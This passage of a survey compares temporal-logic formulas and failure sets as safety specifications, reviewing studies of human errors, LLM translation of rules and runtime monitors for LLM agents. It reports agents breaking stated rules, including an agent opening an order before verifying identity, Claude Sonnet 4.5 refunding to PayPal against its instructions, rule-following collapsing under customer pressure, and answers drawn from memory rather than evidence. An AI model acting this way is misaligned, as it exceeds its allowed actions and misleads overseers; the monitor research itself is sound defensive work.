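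Students also misread "until." About half of the 2021 students thought that "red until green" allows green never to come on. Others thought that red must go off when green comes on. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) shows this second reading beside the correct one in its teaching slides. An analyst who misreads "until" in either way could approve a formula that doesn't match the requirement.

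The next table shows three mistakes that participants made when writing formulas, with the lights replaced by events from the stove and hospital examples.

| Requirement | What people wrote | Correct formula | A run that the wrong formula misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever there is smoke, the alarm sounds then or later | $\text{smoke}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{alarm}$ | $\mathbf{G}(\text{smoke}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{alarm})$ | Smoke at step 2 and no alarm: passes |
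| The robot gives the drug exactly once | $\mathbf{F}(\text{give}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{give})$ | $\neg\text{give}\;\mathbf{U}\;(\text{give}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{give})$ | Two doses, then none: passes |
| The robot is never away three steps in a row | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\text{away}$ | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{away}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{away}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\text{away})$ | Three steps in the kitchen, then one away: fails |

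Leaving out "always", as in the first row, was the most common mistake in the 2022 study. The wrong formula in the second row requires only that there be a last dose, so it would let a robot give ten. Fourteen people made this mistake in the later study, including, by our count, four of the roughly ten symposium researchers who would have seen the question. Beginners made the third mistake, which makes the rule too strict by forbidding the robot to be away at any step from the fourth on. For three-step runs of the stove model that start in the kitchen, this mistake raises the probability of failure from 0.024 to 0.154.

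Specialists also make mistakes with LTL. Some participants wrote $\mathbf{G}\,\text{red}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg\text{red}$ when they should have left out the "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). By the usual definition of "until", this formula holds for every run in which red is off at the first step, but Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. Their project began at a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out.

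### Whether people notice a bad formula

An analyst who reviews a definition has to check whether every run that passes is acceptable. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people, 13 of whom said they knew formal methods well, to make this kind of judgment. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with an STL formula that restricted how one team could move. They had to decide whether all the runs that satisfied the formula would win the game, some would lose it, or no run could satisfy the formula.

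The average score was 45 percent, while guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. Replacing the symbols with English words or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Participants also tended to approve the formulas, so they were usually right about those that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. For a safety review, this is worse than a tendency to reject formulas, because the missing "always" and the repeated doses above are both cases where a formula allows too much.

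Hurley and colleagues tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas in a similar game, with two possible answers instead of three. Some had to draw runs that satisfied the formula before they answered, and for some of these participants a program rejected any run that violated the formula. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Accuracy was 62 percent without drawing, 66 percent with drawing and 67 percent with drawing and the program's help, but the differences were not statistically significant.

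The drawings suggest that people missed that a formula allowed a loss because they found only winning runs. They could follow the formula, and were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it.

The two experiments show that people are bad at checking temporal formulas, but not that they would be better at checking failure sets, because neither experiment gave a comparison group the same requirement written as a set of losing positions.

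### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

A formula can also match the analyst's intent exactly and still give a misleading result. For example, "Every request is answered", $\mathbf{G}(\text{request}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{answer})$, holds in any run without a request, such as one where the server has crashed and accepts no requests. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it happens because an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

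Suppose the stove robot must call for help as soon as a fire starts, $\mathbf{G}(\text{fire}\rightarrow\text{call})$, but its phone is broken, so it never calls. Only about one in 418 three-step runs contains a fire, so a tester who simulates 100 runs has a 79 percent chance of seeing no violation. Even an exact calculation gives a failure probability of just 0.00239, although the robot fails in every fire. The tester should also report the fraction of runs with a fire in which the robot calls, which is zero here.

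The missing "always" makes this problem worse. Without it, the smoke alarm formula applies only to the first step, so every run that begins without smoke passes vacuously.

Software can detect vacuous satisfaction by making the formula harder to satisfy and checking it again. For the server, it replaces "answer" with "false", which turns the formula into $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{request}$. If the system satisfies this too, no request ever occurs and the original result was vacuous. More generally, the software replaces one part of the formula at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula stricter. If the stricter formula still holds, the result did not depend on that part. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues cite papers from 1997 and 2007 on such checks.

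Failure sets can also be written wrongly. If the analyst enters a temperature limit in Fahrenheit and the simulator works in Celsius, no run may reach the set, and the system will appear safe. A simple precaution is to test a deliberately terrible policy and check that it fails.

### Mistakes in failure sets

No experiment seems to have measured how often engineers make mistakes when writing failure sets. The closest evidence comes from access control. An access-control policy defines the set of requests a computer system should refuse, such as a student's request to grade an assignment, much as a failure set defines forbidden states. Whether a request is forbidden usually doesn't depend on the order of events.

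In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues gave people a written description of a policy and four formal versions, of which one was correct, one allowed too much, one allowed too little, and one did both. Of the 50 people who had to choose without help, between 40 and 46 percent picked the correct version, depending on the policy. Those who chose wrongly mostly picked a version that only allowed too much or only allowed too little. The participants were crowd workers with some programming experience, and real failure sets involve physical quantities, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they suggest that leaving out time does not make a definition easy to check.

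A failure set is too narrow if it omits harmful states, which can happen because the model itself lacks them. The stove model has no state for a gas leak, so no failure set built on it can include one. The omission is harder to see when the set is learned from images. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the world model's internal states did not represent the block that the ball was supposed to avoid, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the definition.

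The best-documented set of failure states that was too broad is the one Koren and colleagues used for the crosswalk, which included collisions that were the pedestrian's fault. The mistake was visible because it produced failures that looked wrong, whereas a set that is too narrow produces no such evidence.

Thresholds are another source of error. Analysts may choose a round number, or one their sensors can measure, and that choice can determine whether a run counts as a failure. In the aircraft encounter described earlier, the planes came within 520 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically. Raising the horizontal limit from 500 feet to 550 changes that run from a pass to a failure.

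A failure set may also use a proxy that leaves out some of the harm. If a driving test counts only collisions that involve the test car, it misses a crash between two other cars that the test car causes by swerving. In the stove model, the rule against three steps away was a similarly poor proxy for fires.

Temporal logic doesn't avoid any of these problems, because the analyst still has to choose the quantities and limits in each basic statement. The analyst also has to make decisions about timing when writing the formula, and can get any of them wrong.

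But an engineer who needs timing in a failure set has to program it into the state, where similar mistakes are possible. If the counter for the stove rule triggers at two steps away instead of three, the probability of failure within three steps rises from 0.024 to 0.093. The experiments on LTL therefore can't show which approach is more reliable for rules about order or duration. Someone would have to compare formulas with hand-written counters to find out, and apparently nobody has.

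### Translation by language models

People find formulas hard to write, so many researchers now use language models to translate ordinary-language requirements into them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents built on language models. It calls specification the bottleneck, because a verifier that uses the wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan.

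The Planetarium benchmark tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is used to describe a starting situation and a goal to a planning program. With no examples, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL syntax 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its output had the right meaning. The best model with extra training was right in meaning 34.2 percent of the time. These figures don't measure errors in temporal logic, and they are weak evidence about current models.

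Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write syntactically valid LTL more than 90 percent of the time but often get the meaning wrong. A 2025 method reduces these errors by breaking a complex requirement into simpler parts. The review found no study in which the meaning was wrong less than 10 percent of the time on open-ended tasks.

The review's evidence is thin, however. It rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "very low", and a later check found ten eligible studies that its original search had missed. The review also covers a 2025 study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 translated plans and rules for a model checker. The resulting judgments about whether plans followed the rules scored 96.3 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Nobody verified that the translated plans matched the originals, so the translations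 could still contain errors.

Newer methods try to catch mistakes during translation. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses a closed loop to translate into STL, and *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives the model tools and rewards its intermediate steps. The *ReasonSTL* benchmark includes special statements for a signal rising or falling past a threshold, which addresses an ambiguity in ordinary language. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula for "blue will turn on", they meant that blue is on now or later, but some participants reasonably required it to be off first.

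Even a better model could not resolve such an ambiguity alone, because the wording allows both readings. Someone has to ask the person who wrote the requirement which one they meant.

### Learning formulas from examples

Another way to avoid writing a formula is to give a program examples of good and bad runs and have it find the shortest formula that the good runs satisfy and the bad runs violate. Short formulas are easier to read and less likely to fit coincidences in the data.

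The result depends heavily on the examples. Suppose the robot is never away for more than one step at a time in the good runs, and is away for three steps in a row in the bad ones. A rule that forbids two steps away in a row then fits the data as well as the intended rule, which forbids three, and it has a shorter formula. To exclude the shorter rule, the designer has to include a good run with an absence of exactly two steps, and a designer who thinks of this case could probably have written the intended formula directly.

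Recorded runs can also contain errors. Earlier methods allowed for runs with the wrong label, but mostly assumed that the recording itself was correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) considers every run that differs from the recording in at most a chosen number of facts. For a run of ten steps with three true-or-false facts at each step, there are 31 possibilities if one fact may be wrong and 466 if two may be. The learned formula has to agree with at least one possibility for each recording, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. In the paper's tests, this approach recovered formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method did. The user has to know how many errors to allow for, and allowing more makes it easier to mistake real violations for recording errors.

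### Inspection and automatic checks

The experiments give little support to the idea that people can find the mistakes in a temporal logic formula by examining it. This weakens one possible defence of temporal logic, that a wrong formula is at least written down where both people and programs can examine it. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, even logicians relied on a debugging tool that shows example signals for a formula, and they revised their first attempts after seeing what those formulas meant.

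Automatic checks are more promising. A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a run that satisfies one but not the other. For the two versions of "the robot gives the drug exactly once", it could return a run with two doses. The analyst then only has to decide whether two doses are acceptable, which requires no knowledge of logic.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK around this idea. It starts with several candidate formulas, asks the user about runs on which they differ, and drops a candidate once two answers contradict it. They tested it on 50 crowd workers, using three requirements from the earlier LTL studies and the correct and incorrect formulas that participants had written for them. The crowd workers ended up with the correct formula 56 percent of the time. Participants in the earlier studies, who had LTL training,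 had written it correctly 43 and 44 percent of the time.

Most of the improvement came from the "exactly once" requirement, and the differences on the other two requirements were not significant. The crowd workers also had an easier task, since the correct formula was always among the candidates, but they still failed to reach it 44 percent of the time.

This kind of check isn't limited to temporal logic. In the access-control experiment, PICK raised the share of correct choices from 40–46 percent to 60–70 percent. An engineer could compare two failure sets the same way, by looking at states that belong to only one of them. This requires an explicit description of each set, such as a list of inequalities. If a neural network defines a set, it may be impossible to search for every disagreement, and the engineer may have to rely on a sample of images.

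## What each definition reveals about language-model agents

Most of the examples so far involve vehicles and robots whose states are lists of physical quantities. A language-model agent acts through text. A program gives a language model a task and a list of tools, such as a database search or a command that moves a robot's arm. The model replies with either a tool call, which the program executes, or a final answer. After each call, the program adds the result to the text and asks the model for the next step.

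An agent's trajectory is the list of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. Its state is harder to define. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes both the text that the model reads next and the tool state, meaning the information in the agent's databases, files and other tools. The text usually contains the whole history, so a set of forbidden texts could in principle express any safety rule, but it would be as unwieldy as any failure set built from whole histories. In practice, testers check something smaller, often just the final answer.

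This can miss unsafe behavior. Kamath and colleagues tested a customer service agent that had to confirm each customer's identity before doing anything else. When a simulated customer asked to return a digital camera, the agent looked up the order without first confirming their identity, even though a second language model was checking its actions. Looking up an order doesn't change the database, and what the agent says about the order may be correct. But if the customer had been an impostor, the agent would have given away private data.

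Neither a final-result check nor a failure-set check depends on how the agent reached a state. But a failure-set check covers every state in the run, while a final-result check covers only the last. An agent that deletes a customer's records and then restores them from a backup passes the final-result check but enters a failure state on the way. The premature lookup passes both checks unless the state records whether the agent has identified the customer.

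### Right answers from the wrong procedure

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured how far language models' success at giving correct answers differs from their success at following the correct procedure. They wrote twelve task templates with five levels of difficulty and ran seven models on them, 360 times each. In one of the easier tasks, the agent calls a tool that returns the numbers 8, 2 and 46, calls a second tool on each number, and uses a third to add up the results. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do simple arithmetic, so a model can't rely on general knowledge.

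For each task, a program works out the correct sequence of calls and derives constraints from it, written in a version of LTL that can also refer to the data in the calls. The compliance score is

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}$$

A constraint on the order of the whole sequence has a weight of 4. Constraints on the order of a pair of calls and on the number of calls to a tool each have a weight of 3, a constraint on choosing the right branch has a weight of 2, and the two kinds of constraint on arguments have weights of 1.5 and 1. If a task had one constraint of each kind, an agent that broke only the sequence constraint would score 1 − 4/14.5, or about 0.72.

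| Model | Correct answers | Sequence constraints met | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 0.62 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always got the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the sequence more often than any other model, yet most of its answers were wrong. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether a tester measures correct answers or adherence to the sequence.

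DeepSeek-V4-Pro met 95 percent of the constraints on the number of calls and 96 percent of those on exact arguments, so it mostly made the right calls in a different order. Its 15.3 percent figure therefore does not show that it was dangerous in the other 84.7 percent of cases. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many ordering violations happen when models take shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once. With synthetic tools that only do arithmetic, this is harmless as long as no call needs another's result. It would be dangerous if a hospital robot requested the label check and the drug handover at the same time. Elkoussy and Perez leave open how well their figures apply to real tools.

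In their second experiment, they asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, and let them list folders and read files. A grounding rule required every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7 percent of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-31B answered 48.8 percent correctly, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule.

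The models had probably memorized the answers in training. Across all three, the share of correct answers fell from 52 to 24 percent as the projects became less popular, although popular projects may also differ in size and complexity. A tester who checked only the answers, and only on well-known projects, would overestimate how well these agents work on a company's private code.

A refusal satisfies the grounding rule vacuously, because it contains no names to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent. Most of the increase came from refusals, and only 3.4 percent of runs were both grounded and correct. The share of grounded answers among the runs in which the model gave an answer would be more informative.

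### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor placed between the model and its tools can refuse a call before it runs. How early it can detect a violation depends on the rule:

| Rule | When the monitor can judge it |
|---|---|
| Never delete the root folder | When the agent proposes the deletion |
| Identify the customer before opening an order | When the agent proposes to open the order |
| Send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card | When the agent proposes the refund, if the monitor can read the order record |
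| Close each file within three calls of opening it | When the agent proposes the third call |
| Mention only names that appeared in a tool result | When the agent submits its answer |
| Close every opened file eventually | When the run ends |

Elkoussy and Perez enforce only rules that have bad prefixes and judge the other rules after the run. Before each call, their program adds the call to the record and checks each rule separately. It never blocks a call for violating the last rule in the table, because the agent could still close the file later.

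Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, uses a solver to check whether the run, including the proposed call, has any continuation that satisfies all the rules. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens but must never close the system log. Opening the log breaks neither rule immediately, but no continuation can satisfy both, so Agent-C refuses the call. Similarly, a car must be stopped before it reaches a state from which it can no longer brake in time.

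The solver shows only that a suitable list of calls exists, not that the tools will work or that the model will make those calls. Agent-C can block forbidden actions, but it can't make the model perform a required one, so if the model tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

Some rules also depend on facts that are not in the call history. In one test, a simulated customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal, although its instructions forbade this. Agent-C checks for this violation by looking up the original payment method in the order record. The identity rule requires both history, to check that the agent has identified the customer, and state, to check that the customer owns the order.

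Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with models from 2025. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 93.0 percent of the time and GPT-5 91.9 percent on 115 ordinary retail tasks. On 17 tasks in which the customer tried to make the agent break the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 23.5 percent and GPT-5's to 70.6 percent.

With Agent-C, both models followed the formal rules every time because the design blocks every call that violates them. This doesn't show that those rules match the shop's written policy. The more informative result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5 percent of ordinary retail tasks within the rules, up from 76.5 percent, and GPT-5 completed 73.6 percent, up from 71.0 percent.

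Enforcement had mixed effects in Elkoussy and Perez's tests. Blocking a call and warning the model raised compliance scores for five of the seven models, including Gemma-4-31B's from 0.79 to 0.96, but slightly lowered them for the other two. With a stricter version that ended the run after three violations of the same constraint, three models scored lower than with no enforcement. Ending a run gives the agent no chance to correct its mistake. With real tools, ending a run can also do damage, for instance if the agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another.

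### Agents that direct household robots

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that direct simulated household robots. It divides safety rules into state invariants, such as "do not put liquid next to electronics", and ordering constraints, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". State invariants describe failure sets, while ordering constraints need temporal logic or added memory.

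In the tests, the model first translates the rules from English into LTL, then writes a high-level plan, and finally chooses actions for a robot in a physical simulation. At each stage, a program checks the result against correct formulas prepared by experts.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
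| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best translations and plans in this table, but only about a third of its runs were safe. The plans and runs came from different simulators and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole drop to execution. Still, a model's skill at writing formulas is evidently a poor predictor of how safely its robot will move.

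Zhan and colleagues also break down the translation scores by type of rule:

| Model | State invariants translated correctly | Ordering constraints translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.9% | 94.9% |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of errors in the two kinds of definition, and the models made far more errors with state invariants. The main difficulty was conditional prohibitions, such as "when the stove is on, paper must not be nearby". The model has to identify the condition, the forbidden situation and the right objects, then connect them. The result shows that a rule can be hard to formalize even without any order or deadline. It doesn't show that models can handle complicated temporal rules, because the ordering constraints followed a few short patterns.

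Many violations appeared only when the robot moved. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle to a shelf or countertop while keeping it at least half a meter from anything flammable. GPT-5 did not finish the task safely in any of its 100 attempts. In one attempt, the navigation program chose a path without considering safety and took the robot past a towel. The rule is an ordinary failure set, but a high-level plan does not include the robot's path, so checking the plan could not reveal the violation.

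The researchers then added a program that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view. The program still failed in most of the tasks, partly because the camera often did not show the object. It would also put out a candle that someone wanted for light.

In another task, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then tried to open an overhead cabinet, which caused a collision. Reversing the order might not help, because the open cabinet door could block the way to the bottle. To distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, a temporal formula needs to include the positions of the robot, the bottle and the door, as well as the actions "pick up" and "open".

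An agent can also get a high safety score by achieving very little. On long tasks, an agent using Gemma-3-27B and camera images was safe in 87.6 percent of runs but completed the task in only 4.8 percent. Zhan and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs that were both safe and successful.

Many testers instead ask another language model to judge whether a run was safe. When Zhan and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, it recognized 95 percent of the safe runs but missed nearly 83 percent of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong part as unsafe. When an agent was given feedback and tried again, feedback about violations found by the formal checks improved its safety about twice as much as the judge's comments did. However, the formal checks cover only the rules that someone wrote down, and the study sampled only five runs per task.

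### Predicting entry into a failure set

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses failure sets to predict violations. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the expert marks some of these states as unsafe. The agent must never enter an unsafe state.

A program then records runs of the agent and counts how often each abstract state follows another. For household agents, it estimates the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

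$$\hat P(s'\mid s)=\frac{n(s,s')+1}{n(s)+k(s)}$$

where $n(s,s')$ is the number of times the agent made this move, $n(s)$ is the number of moves it made from $s$, and $k(s)$ is the number of states that could possibly follow $s$. The added 1 prevents the program from treating a move as impossible just because it hasn't seen it. If the agent made 20 moves from a state with four possible successors, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4 percent. With few recorded runs, this can greatly overestimate rare dangers.

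The result is a Markov chain. While the agent works, a monitor calculates the probability that the chain, starting from the current state, will never reach an unsafe one. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's input. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on household tasks with an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

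| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37 percent compared with no monitor and kept 80.4 percent of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3 let it complete about as many tasks but left twice as many unsafe runs. The strictest setting was the safest mostly because the agent rarely finished a task.

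For rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues combine the system with a separate monitor, forming what is called a product. One of their traffic rules requires a car to stop within 10 seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. The monitor counts down 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, and the combined system enters a failure state if the count runs out before the car stops. They tested this method on the driving system Apollo, which does not use a language model.

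With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than one second before the violation, and in one of those it came only a hundredth of a second before. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised a false alarm on every safe run.

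### What the abstract state leaves out

These predictions depend on whether the abstract state contains enough information. In Wang and colleagues' main household example, an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time, such as ten minutes, while the stove is on. The abstract state records only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed, so it does not distinguish an absence of one minute from an absence of nine.

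The stove robot from earlier breaks its rule on the third consecutive step away. The chance that it will break the rule on the current trip is 0.24 after the first step away and 0.49 after the second. An abstract state that records only whether the robot has reached the limit merges these two situations and loses the difference in risk.

The robot spends an average of 1.49 steps per trip in the merged state. A Markov chain fitted to many such trips would therefore give it a probability of 0.2401/1.49, or 0.161, of breaking the rule on the next step from that state, and 0.49/1.49, or 0.329, of staying there. The predicted chance of breaking the rule on the current trip is then 0.161/(1 − 0.329), or 0.24, however long the robot has been away. A monitor that intervened when the chance of keeping the rule on that trip fell below 0.7 would act after the second step if it had an exact count, but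 would never act if it used the merged state. The countdown in the driving tests avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues recognize that a state that omits relevant history can bias their predictions. The risk is greater with language models because their input includes that history. An agent that has just received a warning may act differently from one that hasn't, even in the same abstract state, and the chain doesn't reflect this because it comes from runs recorded before the monitor was in use. Wang and colleagues also used only 30 runs per household task, though they calculated that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Even that guarantee would not cover errors caused by a poor choice of abstract states.

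A record of tool calls can also omit information needed to detect a failure. A medical agent might run the required check for drug interactions, receive a warning and recommend the drug anyway. A rule that only requires the check to come before the recommendation would accept this run, so the analyst also has to include the check's result in the rule. Kamath and colleagues do this when they require that the identity check succeed and that the identified customer own the order. Even then, the monitor's information may be out of date by the time the call runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database, but this may not be true in a shop where several employees and agents work on the same orders.
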